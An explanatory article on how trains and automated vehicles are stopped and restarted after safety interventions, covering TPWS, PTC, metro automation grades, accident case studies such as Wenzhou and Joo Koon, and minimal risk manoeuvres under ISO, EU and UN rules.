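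The response to a driver's report about the track depends on what the driver noticed. If the driver has definitely seen a broken rail, the signaller must stop trains from passing over it. If the driver felt a lurch or heard a bang, the signaller must arrange for somebody to examine the line. If the ride was only rougher than before, the driver reports it to the train company's control office instead of the signaller. With these categories, the signaller does not have to judge how worried the driver is from a few words on the radio.

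Staff deliberately switch off protection when recovering a failed train. If another train pushes it from behind, the driver of the assisting train temporarily isolates that train's TPWS. A single locomotive may push a failed passenger train at up to 40 mph (65 km/h) if the air brake works throughout the failed train. Otherwise the limit is 25 mph (40 km/h). The assisting driver must reinstate TPWS as soon as the trains separate, and needs the signaller's authority before moving any further.

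Holding a train can also endanger passengers, who may force the doors open and climb down onto the track. Issue 13 of RSSB's *Passing a signal at danger or an end of authority (EoA)* allows a train on its way to a more convenient location to pass a red main signal if the local signal box instructions permit this. The aim is to get the whole train into a platform so that passengers can get off there instead.

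### Positive Train Control in the United States

US law defines Positive Train Control (PTC) by the accidents it must prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, unauthorised entry into work zones, and movements through switches in the wrong position (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024). As of 2024, 37 railroads had tracks under the requirement, including seven in Class I, the category for the largest companies.

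PTC, like ETCS, compares the train's speed with the distance it needs to stop. An American freight train that brakes at 0.25 m/s² from 80 km/h needs nearly a kilometre, four times as much as a passenger train that brakes at 1 m/s². A check at the signal would be far too late, so PTC has to predict the overrun and brake beforehand.

Where railways cross on the level and all the routes have PTC, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires it to be able to enforce a stop on every route. If a line without PTC crosses one with it, one permitted arrangement is a derail combined with a speed limit of 20 mph (32 km/h) on the line without PTC. A derail is a track device that forces an overrunning train off the rails before it reaches the crossing. The designers accept some harm from a low-speed derailment in order to prevent a collision.

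For work zones, the train needs authority and verification from the dispatcher, the US equivalent of a signaller, or from a responsible worker on the track. This is similar to lockout because one of the people at risk can withhold permission. Unlike a padlock, it depends on correct communication and on somebody having entered the work zone's limits correctly.

The federal rules are less specific about how a train recovers from an enforced stop. FRA (2012) defines the older automatic train stop as a system that applies the brakes until the train has stopped, with no condition for holding the train afterwards. A PTC train that has stopped short of its limit still has no authority beyond it, and the equipment would intervene again if the crew carried on. The dispatcher has to extend the authority before the train can pass the limit. Each railroad's operating rules largely determine how the crew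 reports the stop and what the crew and dispatcher must establish before the dispatcher extends the authority.

Track workers need another form of protection if the system fails. The part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains *Positive Train Control Systems* also requires railroads to teach these workers, with periodic exercises or simulations, to recognise failures of computer-based train control and use other methods of protection.

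The next table compares who or what enforces each condition when a train has passed its limit in Europe.

| Condition for going on | ETCS level 1 | ETCS level 2 | TPWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver acknowledges the stop | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment |
| Driver reports to the signaller | Rule book | Rule book | Rule book |
| No emergency stop order is pending | Equipment | Equipment | Rule book |
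| Signaller permits the movement | Rule book | Rule book | Rule book |
| Route is set and line is clear | Rule book | Equipment, if the train receives a full new authority | Rule book |

Level 2 provides the strongest technical protection, but it depends on correct data in the radio block centre. In 2017, signalling computers on the Cambrian line in Wales lost temporary speed restrictions after a restart.

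### Grades of automation on metros

On a driverless metro, the equipment and the control centre have to take over the driver's tasks. The standard IEC 62267, *Railway applications* (2009), sorts metro lines into grades of automation according to whether staff or equipment perform each task.

| Grade | Acceleration and braking | Watching the track | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, on-sight | Driver | Driver | Driver |
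| 1, non-automated | Driver, under supervision | Driver | Driver |
| 2, semi-automated | System | Driver | Driver in the front cab |
| 3, driverless | System | System | Attendant |
| 4, unattended | System | System | None |

The step from grade 2 to grade 3 matters most for stopping, because nobody on board is responsible for watching the track any more. The step to grade 4 matters most for restarting. A grade 3 train has an attendant who can look at a faulty door or speak to an ill passenger. On a grade 4 train, control centre staff have to rely on cameras, sensors and intercoms, or send somebody.

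The standard applies only to urban systems on tracks that no other traffic uses. It excludes main-line railways, where level crossings and long open stretches make the track harder to supervise, and does not automatically apply to small people movers inside airports. For grade 4, the standard assigns every listed function to the technical system alone, except emergencies, which it assigns to the technical system, the control centre's staff, or both.

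IEC 62267 is a guideline that lists foreseeable hazards and possible safeguards, but it does not require a safeguard for every hazard. The safeguards include monitoring by the control centre, checks that the track is clear, manual operation of trains and removal of stranded trains. The railway authority decides, in agreement with the safety regulator, which risks are tolerable and which safeguards the line needs. Two metros that follow the standard can therefore have different rules on which stops the control centre may clear remotely.

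The 2009 edition of IEC 62267 is still current, and IEC's catalogue gives it a stability date of 2028. The newer, related standard on train control systems (IEC, 2025) covers grades 1 to 4 and allows for lines where only part of the route has the equipment. On such a line, the control centre's powers over a stopped train could change from one section to the next.

### Clearing a stop from the control centre

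A remote release is reasonable if the control centre can establish that the cause of the stop has gone and that the train will not hurt anyone when it moves. How well the centre can establish this depends on what stopped the train.

A door fault usually occurs at a platform. IEC 62267 counts a door as closed and locked only if passengers cannot open it. If a bag keeps a door open, the control centre can reopen and close the doors, then release the train once the sensors confirm that every door is locked. If one sensor still shows a fault, the door may be open or the sensor may be defective, and a platform camera may not show which. Somebody then has to examine the door and, if necessary, lock it out of use. The release should also depend on whether anything is trapped, since a thin strap can pass between closed doors without affecting the sensor.

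An obstacle alarm is harder to clear remotely. Suppose a sensor at the end of a platform detects something entering the track. If cameras cover the whole area and show a newspaper on the rails, the control centre may be able to release the train. If a person might have walked into the tunnel, camera images of an empty station are very little evidence that the track is clear. Staff would have to search the tunnel, or ride on the next train and drive it slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. At 15 km/h, with a reaction time of two seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the train needs about 17 metres to stop.

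If the train's obstacle detector has touched something, the control centre should not move the train based on its cameras. A person who survived the impact could be under the train, out of view of any camera, and moving it could kill them.

When a passenger alarm goes off, it is usually better to let the train continue to the next station than to stop it immediately, unless somebody is caught in a door or the alarm goes off as the train leaves the platform. If stations are a kilometre apart and the train averages 36 km/h, it reaches the next platform in at most 100 seconds. If it stops in a tunnel, staff who have to walk 500 metres to it at 1 m/s need more than eight minutes, plus the time it takes to make the track safe to enter.

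*Railway applications*, a standard on passenger alarms in urban rail, sets requirements for the voice link to the driver or control centre and for operation when parts of the alarm system fail. Control centre staff can clear a false alarm once they have spoken to the passenger and seen the carriage on camera. If nobody answers, a child may have pressed the button and run away, or the only passenger may have collapsed.

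A train can lose its position even when nothing is wrong at the place where it stands. On many automated lines, the system keeps trains apart by calculating where each one is. If a train's computer restarts in a tunnel, the system has to block the whole stretch in which the train could be. The control centre must not just enter the position it believes to be correct, since a mistake could allow another train to run into the stationary one. The 2017 collision at Joo Koon in Singapore followed an error in the signalling system's record of a train.

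Some systems can let the train creep forward under strict limits until it passes a transponder and determines its position again. This requires independent proof that the track ahead is empty. Without it, a qualified staff member has to board the train and drive it on sight.

If trains run every 90 seconds and an employee needs ten minutes to reach a stopped train, six more trains will arrive behind it in the meantime. Some of them may have to stop in tunnels, where passengers can set off more alarms. An operator can shorten the wait by stationing staff along the line or keeping attendants on some trains, even though a grade 4 system does not need them for normal running.

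## Railway restarts that failed

Each of the following failures began with a stop that worked as designed. A driver, dispatcher or computer then let a train move without accurate information about the state of the line.

### Drivers who reset the brake and drove on

British railway staff call it "reset and continue" when a driver releases the brake after a TPWS stop and drives on without speaking to the signaller. *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft by the industry's Train Protection Strategy Group, counts 41 such events up to the end of 2014. By then, TPWS had stopped 929 trains that passed a red signal, so this happened after about one stop in 23.

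The events became rarer after 2008. Thirty of the 41 happened before the end of that year, and the other 11 in the next six years. From 2005 to 2014, TPWS stopped an average of 0.2 trains a day after they passed a red signal. At that rate, it stopped about 440 trains from 2009 to 2014, or about 40 for every event.

An incident at Purley, south of London, on 18 August 2006 shows how quickly it can happen. A freight train had stopped in the station in a position from which the driver could not see its signal, which was red. The signal for the next platform turned green, and the driver took it for his own. RAIB's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, gives the sequence:

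- 11:03:02: the freight train starts.
- 11:03:09: it passes the red signal.
- Before 11:03:30: TPWS stops it 35 metres beyond the signal.
- 11:04:01: it moves off again.

TPWS normally holds the brakes on for 60 seconds. This driver was able to move off 52 seconds after passing the signal because removing and reinserting the key that selects the direction of travel had cancelled the brake demand. He still believed he had a green signal. He had used the TPWS override button shortly before, when leaving the freight yard, and RAIB thinks this probably confused him.

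Unlike the signaller, the freight train's driver did not know that the route ahead was set for a passenger train. The passenger train had just started from the next platform, and its driver saw the danger and stopped. The freight train ran through points set against it and continued for about 1.5 km. Its locomotive lacked the radio the signaller needed to call the driver directly, so the signaller had to turn a signal further along the line to red.

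A similar incident on the London Underground in 2020 came closer to a collision. On the Metropolitan line, an arm beside the track rises when a signal is red. If a train passes the signal, the arm strikes a lever on the train and applies the brakes. On the evening of 21 June, this equipment stopped a Chiltern Railways passenger train that had passed a red signal near Chalfont & Latimer station at almost 97 km/h. The driver thought the equipment had braked the train for no reason. RAIB (2021) reconstructed what he did next, and the times below are measured from when the train stopped.

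| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Driver resets the equipment |
| 9 seconds | Train moves off |
| 31 seconds | Train reaches 43 km/h |
| 60 seconds | Train runs through points set for another train |
| About 75 seconds | Train stops 23 metres from a stationary train |

The other train had been leaving the station on a green signal. The signal turned red when the signalling detected the overrun, and the driver stopped at once.

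London Underground's trains on this line had a device that limited them to 16 km/h for three minutes after a reset. The class of Chiltern train involved did not have it. At 16 km/h, the train would have needed about two minutes to cover the 530 metres to the junction, twice as long as it took, and could have stopped within about 10 metres, assuming braking at 1 m/s². Another Chiltern class had the device, but its speed limit lasted only 10 seconds, in which a train at 16 km/h travels about 45 metres.

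RAIB recommended that Chiltern review the risk of such resets on Underground tracks. *RAIB Report*, a letter from the regulator ORR (Stewart, 2025), lists this recommendation as closed.

### The new cab display

The original TPWS display made it easy to misunderstand why a train had stopped. The same light flashed whether the train had passed a red signal, approached one too fast or braked because the driver acknowledged an AWS warning too late. No alarm sounded when a train passed a red signal. The display's position also varied between train types, so a driver could overlook it. If the driver had pressed the reset button, the light went out after a minute and the brakes released.

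When one train company first ran TPWS exercises in a simulator, some drivers did not realise that TPWS had braked the train. Others shut down the driving desk and restarted it, which cleared the brake demand.

RSSB's *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)* summarises research from 2007 to 2009 that tested displays to help drivers identify the cause of a stop. The preferred design has three indicator lights and a recorded voice that announces when the train has passed a red signal or gone too fast. Restarting the desk no longer releases the brakes. The industry made this display compulsory for new trains. It judged refitting existing trains too expensive to require in general and left the decision to each company.

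The fall in reset-and-continue events after 2008 is weak evidence that the new display worked, because older trains could keep the original one and companies also improved their training. One company also began checking train data daily for stops that drivers had not reported. According to the Train Protection Strategy Group, unreported stops on that company's monitored trains fell almost to zero.

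The new display corrects the driver's mistaken belief about why the train stopped, but it does not give the signaller control over the brakes, so a driver who understands the warning can still ignore the rule. RSSB's *Train operations* reports that the number of red signals passed rose over the three years to 2023/24, so drivers have also had to apply the rule more often.

### Wenzhou, 2011

On 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou in eastern China. Two high-speed trains were approaching the city on the same track. Beijing Review (2011) puts the number of people on the first, D3115, at 1,072, and on the second, D301, at 558. The official Chinese report gives this sequence, here to the nearest minute:

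- 20:22: a damaged track circuit, which uses current in the rails to detect trains, causes the protection system to stop D3115.
- 20:24: the dispatcher sends D301 from the previous station towards Wenzhou.
- 20:29: D3115 starts to move again.
- 20:30: D301 runs into the back of it.

The collision killed 40 people and injured nearly 200, according to Xin (2011), in *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'*.

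The driver of D3115 had permission to continue, because the dispatcher had told him beforehand to pass any red signals on sight at no more than 20 km/h. But he first had to override the protection system, which took more than seven minutes. During that time he repeatedly failed to reach the dispatcher.

The dispatcher's screen meanwhile showed the track as empty. A fuse had blown in the signalling equipment, which kept sending the last status from before the failure, when the track was clear, so the signals behind D3115 stayed green. Railway Gazette reports that a station technician noticed three faulty signals but missed a fourth, which was showing a false green. The lightning damage stopped D3115, which was the fail-safe outcome, but it also allowed D301 to run towards the stopped train at speed.

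Restarting D3115 sooner would not have removed the danger. At 20 km/h, it would have covered only about 330 metres a minute, and the signals between it and the much faster train behind it were green.

The government ordered a two-month safety check of the railways and lowered operating speeds. A train that runs a fifth slower needs about a third less distance to brake, but its driver still has to see the obstacle in time. The investigation blamed 54 people and found serious design flaws, procurement mistakes and missteps by the controllers, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011).

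RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield* (2023) describes a British incident in which the second train's low speed helped prevent a collision. The first train had stopped about 760 metres beyond a red signal. Some 17 minutes later, the second train entered the same section on a yellow signal. Its driver was travelling at only about 32 km/h, saw the first train's tail lights and stopped 75 metres short of it.

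### Joo Koon, 2017

On Singapore's East-West Line, new signalling software surrounds each train with a protective "bubble" that other trains must not enter. On 15 November 2017, a train lost this protection on the way to Joo Koon station. Based on a statement by the Land Transport Authority (LTA), Giam writes in *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers* that the first of two bubbles failed as the train left its depot, and the second failed when the train passed a trackside device at Clementi.

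At 8:18 the train stopped at Joo Koon because of a signalling anomaly, and its passengers got off. A second train stopped 10.7 metres behind it, according to *Signal fault to blame for Joo Koon MRT collision* (2017). At 8:20 the first train closed its doors. Before it could leave, the signalling system set the second train moving and it hit the first, according to Bernama's *Train was run inadvertently without software protection* (2017). The impact injured some people on board.

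Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision* reports the preliminary finding that the system had treated the first train as having three cars instead of six. Each car is about 23 metres long, so if the system located the front of the first train correctly, it would have calculated a gap of about 80 metres when the actual gap was 10.7 metres. The second train's equipment worked, but it used the wrong length for the first train.

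*Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* attributes the collision to the software's logic. Several failures had to occur in a particular order to remove the protection, and the supplier, Thales, had not anticipated that sequence. Testing each failure separately would not have revealed the fault. According to LTA's *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents*, the line's operator did not cause the collision.

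Trains had been switching between the old and new signalling systems along the line. The authorities immediately separated the two systems, so westbound passengers had to take a bus between Joo Koon and the next station. Torque reports that Thales also modified the incompatible trackside circuit that had removed the bubble and began to correct the software. Since April 2018, engineers have been able to run further tests on the new signalling at a simulation laboratory in Singapore before using it on the line, according to LTA's *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different*.

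### The Cambrian line, 2017

The Cambrian line in Wales uses ETCS level 2. Its radio block centre computer restarts itself when its software cannot resolve a situation. Trains then receive no movement authority until staff have checked and unlocked the system. This design is cautious, but staff had to make the check often because the computer was restarting 10 to 12 times a year.

RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes a restart that removed seven temporary speed limits, all of them at level crossings:

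- 19 October, about 23:10: the computer restarts after a train requests part of a movement authority that now belongs to another train.
- 23:19: the signallers allow normal running.
- 20 October, 07:17: the morning service begins, and three trains cross the affected line without their drivers reporting anything.
- About 10:02: a fourth train passes through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reports a fault.

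Nobody was hurt. The speed limits gave people at the crossings enough time to see a train and get clear. If a person can see 150 metres along the track, a train at 30 km/h arrives 18 seconds after it comes into view, but a train at 80 km/h arrives in less than 7.

The computer stored permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but temporary limits in memory that a restart erases. A separate server was supposed to resend the temporary limits, but the part of its software that RAIB calls the "Operation thread" had stopped working, probably because it tried to read a corrupted database.

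The same thread updated the signallers' screen. After the thread failed, the screen kept showing the limits from before the restart, with green flags marking them as active. The signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list before clicking a button to unlock the system. The screen matched the list, and the software had wrongly enabled the button, so everything they could see indicated that it was safe to resume.

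The flags normally return to the screen one at a time as the server confirms each limit, but after this failure they all came back at once. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this sign of a fault. An error message also appeared briefly on a screen in the equipment room, where nobody normally works.

The server met safety integrity level 2, but speed supervision as a whole required level 4, so the designers relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The check could work only if the information on the signallers' screen came by a separate path from the data sent to the trains. The software specification omitted this requirement, and the safety reviewers did not notice.

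The designers of a French high-speed line had planned to use a similar system. Before the line opened, they moved the temporary limits into permanent memory so that nobody would need to check them after a restart. This also happened to remove the weakness that later affected the Cambrian line.

After the incident, staff at first re-entered all the limits by hand following each restart and sent a test train over the line. Later they had to trigger a second restart, check that the limits had loaded, and confirm this with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also began a daily check that trains were receiving the limits. A software update in March 2019 removed the cause of this type of restart.

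A year after RAIB published its five recommendations, ORR's *RAIB Report* (2020) listed one as implemented. Stewart's *RAIB Report* (2024) listed two more as closed, including the one that addresses the failed transfer of speed limits.

Two trains collided on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan Line in March 2019 during a test of new signalling. According to EMSD, the government department that investigated, a standby computer had taken over from the main one without the data for a crossover between two tracks, so the protection system could not stop both trains from entering the crossover together. The data was missing because of a programming error that the contractor had introduced while correcting the software. A takeover by a standby computer needs the same checks as a restart, because safety data can be lost in either.

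### Permission and knowledge of the line

Permission to move is a decision by a person or system with the authority to make it. Verified knowledge of the line is evidence that the track ahead is in the condition the decision assumes. At Purley and Chalfont & Latimer, the drivers had neither. Train D301 had permission to enter a section that only appeared to be empty. On the Cambrian line, trained staff gave permission after carrying out the required check, but the evidence they checked was out of date.

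The table covers what would have happened if a person had needed to release the train, or the line in the Cambrian case, before anything could move.

| Case | Person who decides | Information available | Would the release have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purley, Chalfont & Latimer | Signaller | Correct indications of trains and routes | Yes, if the equipment enforced it |
| Wenzhou | Dispatcher | A screen that showed an empty track | No, unless the dispatcher confirmed where D3115 was |
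| Joo Koon | Somebody in the second train's cab | A train 10.7 metres ahead | Probably |
| Cambrian line | Signallers | A screen with old data | No, because they did release the line |

For the British drivers, the equipment would have to enforce the release that the rules already required. For example, the brakes could stay on until the driver entered a code from the signaller. The signaller at Purley would have refused to give one, because the route was assigned to another train. But a broken radio or telephone could then leave a train stranded for a long time. The temporary speed limit on London Underground trains is a compromise, since it needs no communication and gives everybody more time to notice a mistake.

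At Wenzhou, requiring a release for D3115 would have made no difference, because its driver already had permission and the fatal decision was about the train behind. The dispatcher could still have worked out that the line was not clear, because D3115 had left the previous station and had not yet arrived at Wenzhou South. A rule against sending a second train into a section with known signalling faults until the first has arrived would probably have prevented the collision, but it would cause long delays on a busy line.

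Whether a manual release would have prevented the Joo Koon collision depends on where the person was looking. Somebody in the front cab would have seen the train ahead. Somebody in the control centre who relied only on the signalling data might have released the second train for the same reason the software did. Trains on a busy metro often stop behind one another, so it would be more practical to require a manual release only after a reported anomaly than after every stop. Staff at Joo Koon were emptying the first train because of such an anomaly.

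A human release can also make a safe situation dangerous. RAIB (2025) investigated a collision at Redcar level crossing in north-east England. The signaller had opened the crossing to road traffic and forgotten about it. When he tried to clear the signal for a passenger train, the interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting routes and signals) correctly kept the signal red because the crossing was open. He then overruled the interlocking by authorising the driver to pass the red signal, and the train hit a car.

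Before giving permission, the signaller at Redcar needed to find out why the signal would not clear. On the Cambrian line, the signallers needed evidence that did not come through the failed server. Asking a second signaller to look at the same screen would not have helped, because that signaller would have been relying on the same server.

Drivers on the Cambrian line receive weekly notices of temporary speed limits, independent of the cab display, and must report any limits missing from the display. The first three drivers reported nothing, and the fourth reported the fault only after passing the crossing too fast. RAIB suggests that drivers may trust the display more than their memory of the notices.

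The test train provided better evidence, because its driver drove slowly and confirmed that each limit appeared on the display. But a test run takes time. The technician began trying to restore the system at about 10:11, and normal service resumed at 15:50. Until then, signallers and drivers kept trains running with spoken and written instructions.

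## The minimal risk manoeuvre of automated vehicles

When an automated vehicle can no longer drive, it stops by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition. The vehicle usually has traffic around it, unlike a train stopped after a signalling failure, which stands on track that other trains should not enter. The vehicle's software may have less than a second to choose where to stop.

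The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines the minimal risk manoeuvre and the minimal risk condition slightly inconsistently. It describes the manoeuvre as "aimed at minimising risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition", but defines the condition as a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre is therefore supposed to leave the vehicle safe, while the condition, like BSI's version, requires only a lower risk.

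ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), Part 1 of ISO 23793, covers the manoeuvre for cars and other light vehicles. It describes the manoeuvre as the last countermeasure of an ADS, used only when the system cannot continue the driving task, so a taxi waiting for a delivery van to move is still driving normally. The aim is to stop as safely as possible rather than as quickly as possible, and the car may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane.

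Two other functions can brake the car automatically. Collision avoidance reacts to objects in the car's path and continues to work during a minimal risk manoeuvre. A failure mitigation strategy, which is a function of the vehicle rather than the ADS, brings the car to a controlled stop when a failure is so severe that the ADS can no longer control the car's motion.

### From trigger to standstill

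ISO names three typical triggers for the manoeuvre: a failure in the ADS or the vehicle, a risk of leaving the operational design domain, and a person in the driver's seat who does not take over when asked. The last applies only to Level 3 systems, which rely on that person as a backup. The EU regulation also requires that passengers in a driverless vehicle have a way to request the manoeuvre. The ISO standard does not cover how to detect a failure or when to start the manoeuvre, because there are many possible causes and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them.

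For example, a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h on a city street when one of its two main computers overheats. An empty loading bay is 60 metres ahead. The reaction times in this example are invented.

- 0 seconds: the computer shuts down.
- 0.1 seconds: the other computer detects this and takes over.
- 0.5 seconds: the ADS has checked which sensors, brakes and steering motors still work, and selects the loading bay. The hazard lights come on, and the passenger and the remote operator receive a message.
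- 0.5 to 8 seconds: the taxi brakes at about 1.8 m/s² and steers into the bay.
- About 8 seconds: the taxi stands still and applies its parking brake.

Braking to a stop in the lane at 4 m/s² would have taken only 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The taxi would have travelled another 7 metres between the decision and the start of braking, so it could not have used a bay less than 31 metres away without braking harder.

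Under the ISO standard, the ADS cannot automatically return to normal operation once the manoeuvre has started, so the taxi still has to stop even if its overheated computer recovers after three seconds. This prevents a car with an intermittent fault from repeatedly braking and speeding up. The ADS can, however, switch to a different type of stop. If a cyclist rides into the loading bay, for example, the taxi may have to stop in its lane.

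The EU regulation requires the vehicle to record the start of the manoeuvre and the moment it reaches the minimal risk condition, with the reason, position and time. The time only has to be accurate to within one second, which is coarse for a stop that lasts three or four seconds. Investigators would need more detailed data to establish whether the car braked too late.

### Straight, in the lane or on the shoulder

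ISO divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. Part 1 of its standard sets minimum requirements and test procedures for two types of traffic-lane stop, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A draft Part 2 covers the shoulder stop.

In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering to follow the road. This is the simplest type and may be the only one left if the ADS can no longer locate the lane or control the steering. It works poorly on bends. If a car brakes over a distance s on a bend of radius R while its wheels point straight ahead, it moves away from the centre of the lane by about

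s² ÷ (2 × R)

A car that brakes in a straight line at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h, on a bend with a radius of 200 metres, stops 1.5 metres off centre. With 0.85 metres to spare on each side, as in the earlier steering example, it is then partly outside its lane. From 80 km/h on a gentler bend with a radius of 500 metres, it stops 3.8 metres off centre, in the next lane or off the road.

For an in-lane stop, the ADS has to keep steering and locate the lane. ISO's definition of a lane boundary allows the system to use a crash barrier, magnetic markers or its position on a digital map if there are no painted lines. A car with a failed front camera may therefore still be able to follow its lane if the remaining sensors and the map are accurate enough.

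A shoulder stop needs more sensing and steering. The car has to find a free stretch of shoulder, move sideways into it, straighten and stop before it ends. Moving 3.5 metres sideways in five seconds requires a peak sideways acceleration of about 0.9 m/s². Halving the time quadruples the required acceleration, which weakened steering may be unable to provide.

If there is another lane between the car and the shoulder, the ADS also needs to detect traffic approaching from behind. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and a vehicle behind it in the next lane is travelling at 100 km/h. During a five-second lane change, the gap between them shrinks by 56 metres. If the car has already slowed to 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by 97 metres. Changing lanes before braking is therefore often better, although the car then spends longer at higher speed with a fault.

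| Type | Steering | What the ADS has to detect | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | None | Objects ahead | Leaving the lane on a bend, and traffic from behind |
| In-lane stop | Follows the lane | Lane boundaries and objects ahead | Traffic from behind |
| Shoulder stop | Moves sideways and straightens | Also the free shoulder and traffic beside and behind | A failed lane change, and objects or people on the shoulder |

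The shoulder is not always a better place to stop. ISO describes it both as a refuge for vehicles with problems and as a route for emergency vehicles to pass congestion, and a stopped taxi can block this route. If the shoulder is only 1.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide also sticks out into the lane.

### Rules for carrying out the manoeuvre

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and must make the warning more urgent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the start of the request. After a severe failure, it may begin immediately.

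The car then switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane. The system must aim to keep its braking demand at or below 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention, or for longer after a severe failure. These figures are the basis of the 19-second stop from 130 km/h described earlier.

The original regulation, in force since January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h, which made them useful mainly in traffic jams, where a car that stops in its lane adds little danger. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes, but kept the ten seconds and the 4 m/s².

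The EU regulation on driverless vehicles cannot rely on a driver, so it is stricter about what the vehicle must do by itself. Points 3 to 5.2 of its Annex II contain these requirements:

- The ADS must recognise the limits of its operational design domain, such as fog, darkness or missing road markings, and anticipate leaving it. At the limit, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn the operator, if there is one.
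- It must detect its own faults and assess whether it can still perform the whole driving task. A fault that does not significantly affect performance requires a safe response, but not necessarily a stop.
- It must carry out the manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving. If the brakes or steering have lost performance, the manoeuvre has to take this into account.
- The vehicle must slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", considering the surrounding traffic and the road. It must aim for no more than 4 m/s², but may brake harder after a severe failure.
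- It must signal its intention to passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights.

The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 did not change these points, which do not specify how far the vehicle may drive to reach the safest possible place. A car with a failed interior light could easily drive 2 kilometres to the nearest lay-by, but one with a failing brake circuit probably should not. The manufacturer has to set these limits and justify them to the approval authority.

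The regulation sets stricter limits for vehicles with standing passengers. Unless traffic rules specify otherwise, their horizontal acceleration must not exceed 2.4 m/s² or change faster than 5 m/s³. A shuttle at 30 km/h needs 14.5 metres to stop at 2.4 m/s², compared with 8.7 metres at 4 m/s². Under the regulation, exceeding the stricter limits may be appropriate in an emergency. The designer therefore has to decide which faults are urgent enough to risk throwing standing passengers to the floor.

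The United Nations rules on automated driving give manufacturers more freedom. The UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules cover uses from motorways to complex city streets, and the forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so they can apply to vehicles without traditional driver's controls, as UN News reported.

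The drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in the companion global technical regulation. The same amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, removed the brackets that had marked the 4 m/s² braking threshold as provisional. The UN's working party further changed the fallback requirements before the vote, and the final version included these changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

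The new wording is more accurate, since "mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. It also emphasises one particular manoeuvre less. A proposal for official guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that the rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. The vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The examples include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking space.

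One manufacturer could therefore design a car to stop in its lane after a certain fault, while another could design one to drive to a car park. Each would have to defend its choice in the safety case. This flexibility suits a regulation that covers so many types of vehicle and road, but it makes approval depend heavily on how carefully the authority examines the argument. SAE pointed out in April that the draft did not define an unsafe place to stop, which makes such a choice harder to challenge.

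### Minimal risk and acceptable risk

Stolte and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state. A minimal risk condition is the condition the vehicle reaches in response to certain events, and its risk may be higher than people accept.

The objection is easiest to see as a choice between the stops that remain available. Let A be the set of stops that a vehicle can still carry out at a certain place after a certain fault, and r(a) the risk of stop a. The vehicle chooses the stop with the lowest risk. That stop leads to a safe state only if

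min r(a) ≤ r*

where r* is the highest acceptable risk. Suppose that stopping in a lay-by has a risk of 1, stopping in a fast lane has a risk of 6, and the acceptable limit is 2, all in arbitrary units. With working steering, the car reaches the lay-by at a risk of 1. If the steering fails, only the lane is left. A risk of 6 is now the minimum, but it is three times the acceptable limit.

Brettin and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that a stop is not a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle brakes without analysing its surroundings. Such a stop may end in a minimal risk condition, but so may any other manoeuvre. To minimise risk, a system has to perceive its surroundings and compare the possible paths. By this standard, a blind straight stop would not qualify, although ISO classifies the straight stop as the simplest type of manoeuvre. The ISO standard does set detection requirements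 for a straight stop, so the disagreement is mainly about how much information the system needs before it brakes.

A defender of the current rules could reply that the risk of a single stop matters less than the total risk of the service. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Dangerous stops could be tolerable under this definition if they are rare enough.

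Suppose that human drivers cause one injury crash per million kilometres on certain roads, and an automated fleet causes 0.6 in normal driving. If its cars stop in a lane once every 10,000 kilometres, and each stop has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury crash, the stops add 0.1 crashes per million kilometres. The total of 0.7 is still below the human rate, so the manoeuvre is acceptable. If the cars instead stop every 1,000 kilometres, the stops add 1.0 and the total rises to 1.6, which makes the same manoeuvre unacceptable.

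This reply has some merit, but an average can hide the conditions in which stopping is most dangerous. Cars are more likely to reach the limits of their design in fog or heavy rain, when drivers behind them also see less and need longer to brake. A manufacturer who measured the risk of a stop only on dry roads in daylight would underestimate it. The calculation also requires reliable figures on how often cars stop and how often somebody hits them, and a new fleet has few of these.

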